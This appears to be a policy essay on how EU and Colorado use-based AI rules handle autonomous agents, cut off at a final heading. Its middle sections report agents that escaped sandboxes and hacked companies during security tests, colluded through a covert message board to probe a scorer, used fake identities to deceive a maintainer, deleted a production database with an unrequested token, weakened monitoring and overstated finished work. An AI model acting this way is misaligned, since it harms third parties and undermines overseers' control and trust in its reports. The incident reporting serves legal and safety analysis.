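# When AI agents act beyond their deployers' intentions: the gap in use-based regulation

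## What do use-based AI rules assume about the people who use AI?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence in two main ways. Use-based rules set duties according to what an AI system is for. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants has heavy obligations, while one that sells software for recommending songs has almost none, even if both products run on the same technology. Model-level rules apply to the developer of the underlying model, the large trained network on which many different products can run, regardless of how anyone later uses it. Legislators designed the best-known use-based rules before AI agents came into wide use. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions with tools, with limited human involvement between steps. Use-based rules depend on someone having chosen a use, but an agent can take actions that no one chose.

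The European Union's AI Act combines both approaches. As Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents*, EU lawmakers sorted AI systems into risk tiers by intended use, banned some practices outright, and borrowed the idea of checking products before sale from product-safety law. Most of the substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that existing EU safety law covers, or if its maker intends it for one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, such as education or the administration of justice.

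Lawmakers added the model-level part late in the negotiations to cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The most capable of these count as posing systemic risk. A model falls into that class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates it, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026). Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building such a model, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks, as the Commission explains in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

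### One hiring tool, from seller to applicant

Suppose a software firm sells a program that scores CVs, and an employer uses the scores to draw up a shortlist. Under the AI Act's current definitions, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, the software firm is the provider because it developed the system and put it on the market under its own name. The employer is the deployer because it uses the system under its authority. The Act's term "operator" covers both of them, as well as importers, distributors and a few others. For agents, it is more useful to define the operator narrowly as the person who runs the agent and can direct or stop it.

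Whether anyone has serious duties depends first on what the program is for. The European Commission's guidance *Employment* treats a tool that ranks candidates as high-risk even where recruiters can override the rankings, because the rankings are a primary input to the decision. A tool that only organises CV information into a searchable database is exempt because this is a narrow procedural task, and a tool that schedules interviews is also exempt. A tool that helps candidates tailor their own CVs falls outside the high-risk category altogether, since the candidate starts and manages the process. All of these tools could run on the same language model. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement alone does not change a tool's classification.

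The CV scorer is therefore high-risk, and its provider has the most to do, nearly all of it before the sale. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers* lists continuous risk management, relevant and representative training data, technical documentation and automatic logging. activeMind.legal's *Article 16* adds a quality management system, a formal conformity assessment, the CE mark, registration, and corrective action if something is wrong. The provider also writes the instructions for use, which matter more than usual because a system's intended purpose is defined as the use the provider specifies in those instructions, its sales material and the technical documentation.

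The employer's duties follow from those instructions. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the employer to use the system as instructed, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, monitor how the system runs, and keep the logs for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think that even correct use may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a rejected applicant has a right to a clear explanation from the employer of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

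If the software firm built its scorer on a language model licensed from someone else, the model's developer is a fourth party. Nannini and colleagues point out that the law then places separate duties on the developer for the model and on the provider and deployer for the system built on it. The developer's duties stay the same whether its customers use the model to screen CVs or write poems.

Few of the hiring duties bind anyone yet. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts apply in stages: the first bans in February 2025, the duties on developers of general-purpose models in August 2025, and most of the remainder in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI then postponed the high-risk duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Under the amended *Article 113*, the high-risk duties apply from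 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The EU did not postpone the chapter containing the right to an explanation, but that right depends on a high-risk classification whose rules it did postpone, so applicants probably have to wait for it too. The Commission has been able to enforce the model-level duties, including those on the most advanced models, since 2 August 2026, about sixteen months before the main duties on high-risk uses start to apply.

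Colorado's use-based law involves much the same parties. An earlier version, passed in 2024, never took effect, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* imposes duties when a business uses automated technology to "materially influence" a "consequential decision" about a person in one of seven domains, including employment. In hiring, the developer must give the employer a statement of the tool's intended uses, its known limitations and instructions for human review. The employer must notify applicants that it uses the tool and, within thirty days of rejecting one, explain in plain language the tool's part in the decision. The applicant can ask for reconsideration, where commercially reasonable, by a person who has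 authority to override the result and does not simply default to it.

Colorado's law relies even more on a tool's stated purpose than EU law does. A general chatbot falls outside the law if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its acceptable-use policy forbids using it for them. When a decision leads to a discrimination claim, the developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or contracted for.

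The Colorado law covers decisions made from 1 January 2027, a date Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave in *A view from DC* on 20 November. Enforcement may start later. The state's implementing rules were still an interim draft in late October, when Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for a further twelve months after publication. The AI company xAI has also challenged the law in court, and according to the legal news site LawFuel, enforcement is stayed until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction.

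### What the design takes for granted

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act tacitly assumes that one can draw a boundary around a system when it is deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that responsibility can be clearly divided among human actors. The hiring example suggests slightly different assumptions, which are more directly about the people involved.

Use-based rules first assume that a person chooses the system's purpose, which the provider writes down and the deployer follows. Even the Act's category for departures from that purpose, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", covers a *use* of the system, which may result from human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Whether an action that an agent selects for itself can count as intended use or misuse is a separate legal puzzle.

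The system's behaviour also has to stay within bounds that the provider knew when it tested the product, because the conformity assessment comes before the sale. A later change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment. This definition presupposes a product stable enough to compare with its earlier state.

Use-based rules also assume that somebody can answer for the result. Each of the employer's duties, from reading the instructions to suspending use, requires an organisation that has authority over the system and can exercise it. Even without agents, the Act has gaps here. An individual who uses an AI system in a purely personal, non-professional activity has no deployer duties.

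These assumptions are reasonable for a CV scorer, which takes in a document and returns a number. The harm it can do, such as shutting out women or disabled applicants, depends almost entirely on where a person uses that number, so it makes sense to regulate the use. Gardhouse and colleagues concede that the approach is arguably appropriate for traditional AI and even for generative AI.

### What an agent changes

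Neither the AI Act nor its draft technical standards define an agent. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are enough to cover agents, though it calls its views "only preliminary". This looks right, at least about coverage, since the definition of an AI system already includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy" that can influence "physical or virtual environments".

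Nannini and colleagues identify five features that set agents apart. We can see how each feature affects the assumptions above if we replace the CV scorer with a recruitment agent that has a goal, such as filling a vacancy by the end of the month.

The employer chooses the goal, but the agent breaks it into sub-tasks and decides their order. Those sub-tasks can be uses in their own right. For example, an agent might be sold only for scheduling interviews, which is an exempt purpose. If it has forty candidates for ten slots and works out its own order of priority to fill them, it is ranking applicants, a high-risk use that no person chose.

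The agent uses outside tools, such as a calendar, an email account, a web browser or a database. This strains the assumption of known bounds, because what the agent can do depends on which tools are connected to it, and the provider may have known little about those connections when it ran its tests. The agent also adapts, checking the results of its actions and retrying or changing approach when something fails, so its behaviour in the employer's hands may drift from what the provider assessed. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

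The remaining two features bear on who can answer for the result. The agent carries out intermediate steps without a person approving each one, and those steps change things in the world. By the time the assigned overseer looks, the rejection emails have gone out. Suspending the system at that point prevents the next mistake without undoing the last. (The degree varies a good deal. Some agents ask for confirmation before every action, and for those the strain is slight.)

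Even when an agent falls within the AI Act's definition, the heavy duties still depend on its intended use. In Nannini and colleagues' taxonomy, a recruitment agent is high-risk. A coding agent, which can run commands in a terminal, work on cloud infrastructure and deploy software, is subject only to the Act's transparency rules, plus separate EU cybersecurity law if its code ends up in certain products. The coding agent therefore has lighter duties under the Act by default, despite its wider reach.

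Researchers disagree about how serious the mismatch is. Nannini and colleagues hold that the existing framework already addresses the risks in principle, and that a provider should start with an exhaustive inventory of what its agent does, which systems it connects to and whom it affects. Gardhouse and colleagues think policymakers need to change course soon. They disagree partly because they have different agents in mind. Nannini and colleagues set aside systems that alter their own goals or intended domain of use without outside control as "the domain of science fiction". That seems too hasty, because the scheduling agent with forty candidates leaves its intended domain of use without any change of goal, just by finding a way to finish the job.

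### Failed tasks, unauthorised means and missing operators

People speak of agents "going wrong" in several senses, and the law bears on them differently.

An agent may do its task badly. Gardhouse and colleagues open with an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic asked its model Claude to run a small office vending machine at a profit. Claude found suppliers and adjusted stock, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and the business lost money. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Nobody wanted these results, but the system's purpose never changed, and the people in charge could have shut it down on any day of the trial. A failed task like this mostly casts doubt on the assumption about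 known bounds. Product-safety law at least has terms for such failures, though Gardhouse and colleagues find the Act's measures of accuracy, consistency and robustness poorly suited to long chains of actions.

A different problem arises when an agent pursues its assigned task, perhaps very competently, by means that nobody authorised. A recruitment agent told to verify candidates' qualifications might find a stored password and log in to a university's records. The employer chose a lawful purpose, but nobody intended the method, and a rule that covers only purpose barely addresses methods. Both problems can occur in one run. When the vending-machine model was told that it was a computer program and could not deliver goods in person, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team, which was not part of running a shop.

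Other agents have a missing operator, meaning that no identifiable person is in charge or that the person in charge cannot stop the agent. A firm might go bankrupt while its agent keeps running on a prepaid cloud account. A known operator might be willing to stop an agent but unable to, because copies are running on other people's machines. This matters even if the agent is doing its task well and by permitted means. Use-based rules are hardest to apply in this case, because a deployer is by definition someone who uses the system under their authority. The rules may still cover the provider, but the Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules.

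Deliberate misuse differs from all of these because a person chooses the harmful end and the agent follows instructions. Even if that person is hard to catch, the law can attribute the choice to them. Misuse can be harder to recognise when the person is an outsider. If an applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the employer's agent to rank that CV first, this is misuse, because the applicant chose the action and stood to gain from it. To the employer, though, it looks like a case of unauthorised means, because the agent departed from its instructions.

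## What have AI agents done that nobody intended?

The best-documented cases all date from 2026, and most happened during security tests. In these tests, an AI developer or a government body gives an agent a hacking exercise to find out what criminals could do with the model. The agent usually works in a sandbox, a computer environment closed off from other systems. The testers tend to switch off the filters that block hacking in the public version, because the filters would hide the model's real ability. Fewer cases come from ordinary use, and there is less evidence about them.

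### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent must attack software through a specified flaw. Agents escaped their sandbox and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, they ran code on 41 of the processes that serve Hugging Face's datasets, collected credentials for its cloud accounts and internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI was running the agents itself, with no customer involved. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so it is unclear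 whether any legal reporting duty applied to it.

In its first disclosure of the attack, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had gone to Hugging Face for the test's solutions. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research investigated independently and reached a different conclusion about the motive. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had turned a shared store of software packages into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had a way to produce the correct answer to any exercise. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers. About 700 of them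 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by handing in their answers without the attack.

The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". This makes their explanation of the motive less certain than their count of the messages.

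Broken exercises seem to have played a large part. Of the 898 exercises in the test, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of those are probably impossible. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board.

OpenAI had several chances to step in earlier. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note in the package store asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May agents had used the store to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team saw both the message board and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the store. Staff rebuilt it, closed the gaps they knew of and restarted the security tests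 on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents only on 20 July, after an alarm about agents attacking its own network. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the technical report leaves out the prompt that OpenAI gave the agents. This omission matters because the prompt would show what limits, if any, OpenAI had set.

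### Break-ins through an open connection

In response to OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents across six runs. In each exercise, a Claude model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but the environment, built by the testing firm Irregular, had an open connection that neither company knew about.

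One exercise used an invented company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online, broke in and gained access to several hundred rows of production data. In all four, the model at some point identified the company as real in its written reasoning, and it carried on. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package in the hour or so before the registry's security systems removed it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's infrastructure. In a third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

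Neither of the two victims Anthropic reached had noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, among transcripts its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems after finding no way to abort its task. In its September assessment, Anthropic counted seven runs across the four incidents, and a wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

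Meta confirmed on 5 August that its model had hacked another company during testing. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incident to a configuration error like Anthropic's. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the model had behaved much as other companies' models had. Google also confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran, according to Willison (2026).

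### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked agents to solve a security exercise on a simulated network. The agents did not need to escape, because the testers had deliberately given them internet access to download tools, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the Hugging Face attack, took two.

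In the worst sequence, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut down every run within an hour.

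AISI gives several causes for this behaviour and was itself responsible for some of them. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt made the exercise look unsolvable by permitted means. But some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve it properly, so the faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation.

### Two cases from ordinary use

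In April 2026, PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, was using the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine job. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for trying out changes. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which held the company's live database. The deletion took about nine seconds, and the backups disappeared from view along with the data. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, described 30 hours of disruption and the loss of three months of reservations. Railway, which hosts the data, recovered it within half an hour of speaking to Crane. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, dates the deletion to 24 April and lists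 PocketOS as the deployer.

Railway's own account shows that several human choices lay behind those nine seconds. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent had found an access token on the user's machine. The token gave access to the customer's entire account, and Railway's set-up process had not made it obvious that tokens with narrower access existed. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same command, the deletion was immediate and permanent. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to deletions by programs.

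The other case has a less obvious deployer. In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a small performance improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used charting library, and Scott Shambaugh, a Matplotlib maintainer, rejected the change. Willison (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice. The harm was to Shambaugh's reputation. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of commenters sided with the agent.

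For some days nobody knew who was running the agent, and when the operator came forward in mid-February, it was anonymously. The AI Incident Database lists the deployer as unknown. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator had set the agent up to find projects and submit code with very little guidance, and had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. A file describing the agent's personality told it to have strong opinions and included the instruction "Don't stand down". The operator claims not to have ordered the post or read it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

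Shambaugh believes this account, though outsiders cannot check it. In *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, 404 Media urges caution about such stories in general, because much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents, clearly came from people pretending to be agents. If the operator did write or order the post, then the operator used the agent for ordinary harassment.

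### Which kind of failure these were

Nearly all of these agents pursued a lawful task, such as a security test or a routine job in a staging environment, by means nobody had authorised. The clearest breach of instructions involved a model that OpenAI was using internally. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the model had instructions to post results only to Slack, but it spent about an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so that it could post them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

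The PocketOS incident is a mixed case because the agent used a token that nobody had given it for the job and also did the job badly. Deleting the live database fixed nothing. That failure resembles the vending-machine losses in Anthropic's shop experiment more than the attack on Hugging Face, which took considerable skill.

Of these cases, only MJ Rathbun's looked from the outside as if the agent might have no operator. Shambaugh could not find anyone to complain to or sue, but an operator existed, exchanged short messages with the agent and could have switched it off at any time. In none of the cases did a known operator try to shut an agent down and find it impossible. OpenAI's first repairs failed to keep its agents off the internet, but the runs stopped when OpenAI decided to end them.

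### Failed containment or misaligned models?

People who have studied the incidents disagree about the cause. Some say people failed to contain the agents, by leaving a connection open, ignoring an alarm or issuing too powerful a token. Others say the models are misaligned, meaning they behave in ways their developers did not want. The cause matters for regulation because anyone who runs an agent can improve its containment, whereas the developer controls the training that produces the model's tendencies.

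Anthropic changed its explanation of its incidents within six weeks. In July it judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because Claude had been told there was no internet access and had arguably been reasonable to treat what it found as a simulation. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a security failure and two alignment problems. According to the September assessment, which emphasizes misalignment, Claude tended to explain away evidence that its surroundings were real and was willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

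Anthropic based the revision partly on resampling, which means re-running a model from some point in the original transcript, often after editing the evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model, which had stopped on its own in the real incident, kept attacking in most of its re-runs, so the good outcome may have been luck. More encouragingly, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when the transcript contained clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

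Anthropic also built a simulated exercise with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, against roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how far these figures apply outside a simulation, but they suggest that the tendency varies between models, which would be odd if the open connection were the only cause.

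Anthropic concedes that it should not have made strong claims in July about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. The same caution applies to the PocketOS agent's apology, in which it said it had guessed instead of checking. The agent wrote the apology after the deletion, when Crane confronted it, so the apology is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

OpenAI also finds fault on both sides. It calls the attack "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario" and traces part of it to training, where agents sometimes earned rewards for getting around restrictions. In one training run for the main model, such probing became more frequent as training went on. OpenAI stresses that the test conditions were unusual. When it repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and tools, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. It says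 its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Both claims rest on tests OpenAI itself ran after the attack.

The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) emphasized containment in an August letter about Meta's incident. It called "misconfigurations" unacceptable when so much is at stake, and asked for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security will be enough as agents become more capable.

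The AISI incident supports the researchers' explanation. The agent had permission to be on the internet, so there was no containment failure to fix, and it still invented people to deceive a stranger. For Anthropic's incidents, both explanations hold. A sealed sandbox would have prevented them, as Anthropic says, and so would a model that reliably stopped on finding a real target. In a laboratory, the same company is responsible for both the sandbox and the model. PocketOS could have guarded its tokens better, but it had no say in how Anthropic trained Claude.

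Calling an agent "rogue" makes it easier to overlook what people did. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI" for the PocketOS deletion, but acknowledged in the same statement that the command had gone through an old interface without the usual delay. He placed the fault with the customer's software, although Railway had designed both the interface and the process that issued the token. A person who leaves an agent unsupervised for days can also use the word to shift blame to the software. Dropping the word would still not settle the matter in favour of containment, because the resampling results concern how the models behave, whatever anyone calls it.

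### How often this happens

These incidents can't be used to estimate a rate for ordinary use, because most of the agents had a hacking task, no filters and many hours to work. Rates also vary widely between tests. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found them in 10 of 122 runs, including nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because AISI gave every agent internet access, while Anthropic counted all the runs in which Claude might have had it.

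Collections of cases do not help much in estimating how often agents act against their users' intentions either. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly did so, 25 of which involved both overreach and some form of deception. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found nearly 700 incidents in conversations that users posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds*. People post what surprises them, and nobody knows how many uneventful sessions they did not post.

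*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* comes closer to measuring a rate, because it starts from coding sessions rather than complaints. In 1.9% of the sessions in the SWE-chat collection, the agent seriously weakened some monitoring or review process without the user's permission. In 1.8%, it seriously oversold its work, for instance by declaring an unfinished task done. These acts are much milder than breaking into a company, and the sessions may not be typical of coding agents in general. But agents now write so much code that there would still be a great many incidents if the true rates were only a tenth as high.

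Which cases are known also depends heavily on who looked for them. Anthropic found its first three incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search, and the one from January went undetected for about seven months. Anthropic could search because it had kept the transcripts. A small firm that runs an agent may not keep them, and might learn that its agent had broken into a system only if the victim traced the break-in back to the firm.

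## Does an agent's own choice of action count as intended purpose or foreseeable misuse?

Most of the agents in the 2026 incidents had a lawful task and chose an unauthorised way of doing it. Under the AI Act, an agent's choice cannot become part of a system's intended purpose, because only the provider can set that purpose. The choice can count as reasonably foreseeable misuse, but usually only because a person gave a loose instruction or because the agent was working with other software. In most cases, the provider's documents determine the system's classification under the Act before the agent does anything.

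Suppose a software firm sells an office assistant, an agent with access to email, a calendar and shared files. A manager who needs a new accountant types "fill the vacancy". The assistant advertises the job, collects sixty applications, scores them against criteria it drew up itself, and invites the top eight to interviews. The manager never asked for a ranking and sees only eight new calendar appointments. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that rank job applicants, but only if the provider intends them for that use.

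### What the two definitions cover

Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind for it, along with the setting and conditions for that use, but only as the provider sets these out in its documents and "statements". The manager's wishes and the assistant's choices therefore don't count, and neither do intentions the provider didn't state. The assistant's scoring is part of the intended purpose only if those documents or statements cover it.

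The word "statements" might cover some of what the assistant itself says. If the assistant tells every customer "I can rank these candidates for you" and the provider leaves that message in place, an authority could argue that the provider has described a use. But a single stray sentence from the assistant would be poor evidence of what the provider intended.

Under Article 3(13), a use outside a system's intended purpose is reasonably foreseeable misuse only if it may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The definition does not list the system's own behaviour as a cause, so read literally, it does not cover an agent that departs from its intended purpose without a human prompt or the involvement of other software.

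Few agents act alone in that sense. The manager's instruction is human behaviour, and it is easy to foresee that a busy person will type a vague goal. The provider can also foresee that ranking may well result, without predicting each step. The assistant also read applications from an inbox and wrote invitations to a calendar. The definition covers other systems "including" AI ones, so ordinary software seems to count too, and almost everything an agent does outside its own reasoning involves such software. A court might still require more than a routine connection to a calendar.

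"Use" is harder to interpret. On a narrow reading, the manager used the assistant to recruit someone, and the system ranked candidates along the way. On a broader reading, the use includes whatever the system does in response to the manager's instruction. The broader reading makes more sense because the definition is meant to make providers consider what happens outside their instructions. But it becomes strained when an agent running on a schedule finds an old note about understaffing in its memory and starts recruiting by itself.

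What counts as foreseeable also changes over time. Before July 2026, a provider could have argued that nobody would expect an agent to publish a malicious software package to finish an exercise. That argument is much weaker now that Anthropic has published an account of an agent doing so.

### What Article 9 requires the provider to foresee

Treating the ranking as misuse has limited consequences. Article 9 requires providers to manage risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, but it applies only to high-risk systems. Misuse does not make a system high-risk, because classification depends on the intended purpose and misuse is by definition outside it. If the office assistant is not high-risk, Article 9 does not require its provider to consider what happens when a manager types a vague instruction.

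Suppose instead that the firm sells the assistant for recruitment, which makes it high-risk. Article 9(2) then requires the provider to repeatedly identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. The provider must also evaluate the risks from that use and from foreseeable misuse, evaluate other risks that emerge from monitoring after the sale, and adopt measures against them. The monitoring step suits agents best because it is not tied to intended purpose or foreseeable misuse. If the provider learns from monitoring that the assistant writes to applicants' current employers for references, it has to evaluate that risk regardless of who or what chose the action, though this only helps after the assistant has done it at least once.

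Article 9(3) limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this excludes emergent behaviour the provider did not foresee. That seems too pessimistic for the ranking, because the provider could withhold applicants' files from the assistant or make it ask before sending invitations. The limit matters more for behaviour like that in the British test, where an agent invented identities to pressure a stranger, because the provider's only sure remedy might be to remove the internet access that makes the agent useful.

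### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, covers systems that the provider's documents present as broadly applicable without consistently limiting their use or excluding high-risk uses. The intended purpose of such a system "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases", particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable given what the system can do. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use.

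Companies regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are automatically high-risk because people can use them for any purpose, according to DLA Piper (2026). Under paragraph 12, that depends on how the seller describes the tool.

In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, posted a month before the draft, Hacker and Holweg (2026) take a different view of purpose. They hold that a general-purpose system is high-risk only if its provider specifically directed it towards a high-risk use. They point out that under Article 25(1)(c), someone who redirects a general-purpose system to a high-risk use becomes its provider. This rule would be redundant if every general-purpose system were high-risk from the start.

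The two readings give different results for the office assistant, depending on its documents.

| Provider's documents | Paragraph 12 of the draft | Hacker and Holweg's reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Runs your office, including hiring", with a demonstration of a ranked shortlist | High-risk | High-risk |
| "Handles any office task", with no mention of hiring | High-risk, because nothing excludes hiring | Not high-risk until a deployer directs it to hiring |
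| Terms of service exclude hiring, but the website shows the assistant sorting CVs | High-risk, because the website undercuts the exclusion | Probably high-risk, because the website shows a specific hiring use |
| All documents limit it to email, calendar and filing, and exclude hiring | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |

The assistant could behave identically in all four cases. If the provider promises that it handles any office task, paragraph 12 places the full high-risk duties on the provider before the manager even uses it. If every document excludes hiring, the assistant stays outside the high-risk category even when it ranks sixty people. Gardhouse and colleagues note that it has been unsettled whether authorities may look past a provider's stated intent to how people actually use an agent.

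Part of Hacker and Holweg's objection fails because paragraph 12 does not cover general-purpose systems whose providers consistently exclude high-risk uses, so Article 25(1)(c) still has systems to apply to. Their point about intention is harder to answer. A provider that never mentions hiring has not obviously intended it, and paragraph 12 treats a foreseeable use as an intended one even though the Act distinguishes the two. The paragraph is still attractive as policy for agents, because a firm that sells an assistant as able to do anything should not be able to disclaim hiring as an intended purpose when the assistant starts doing it.

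Paragraph 12 is also not law, because the guidelines will not bind anyone even in final form. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission took comments until 23 July and does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026. Its page for the guidelines still presents them as a draft. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* reports no formal timetable for adoption.

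Other parts of the draft make it harder to avoid the high-risk category by dividing a product into pieces. Arthur Cox reports that the Commission would assess complex and agentic systems as a whole. According to Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), the exemptions for minor tasks would not cover parts of a larger system whose joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. A provider whose scheduler, summariser and sorter together produce a shortlist could not claim a separate exemption for each.

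Article 6(3) of the Act does refer to a system's behaviour. A system in an Annex III area loses its exemption from high-risk status if it "performs profiling" of people, which includes automated evaluation of how well they would do a job. An interview scheduler that starts scoring applicants therefore seems to become high-risk through its own behaviour. The rule does not apply to an assistant whose documents exclude hiring, because that assistant was never in an Annex III area.

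Some of the bans also depend less on purpose. Hacker and Holweg argue that the bans on subliminal manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people and social scoring apply to any system that can generally behave in the prohibited way, even if neither the provider nor the deployer intended it. If the assistant began scoring applicants on years of social behaviour, both firms could be in breach. Taken literally, this reading is too broad, because almost any capable agent could do these things. But it shows that EU lawmakers were able to write rules about an agent's conduct.

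### Faroldi's case against risk assessment

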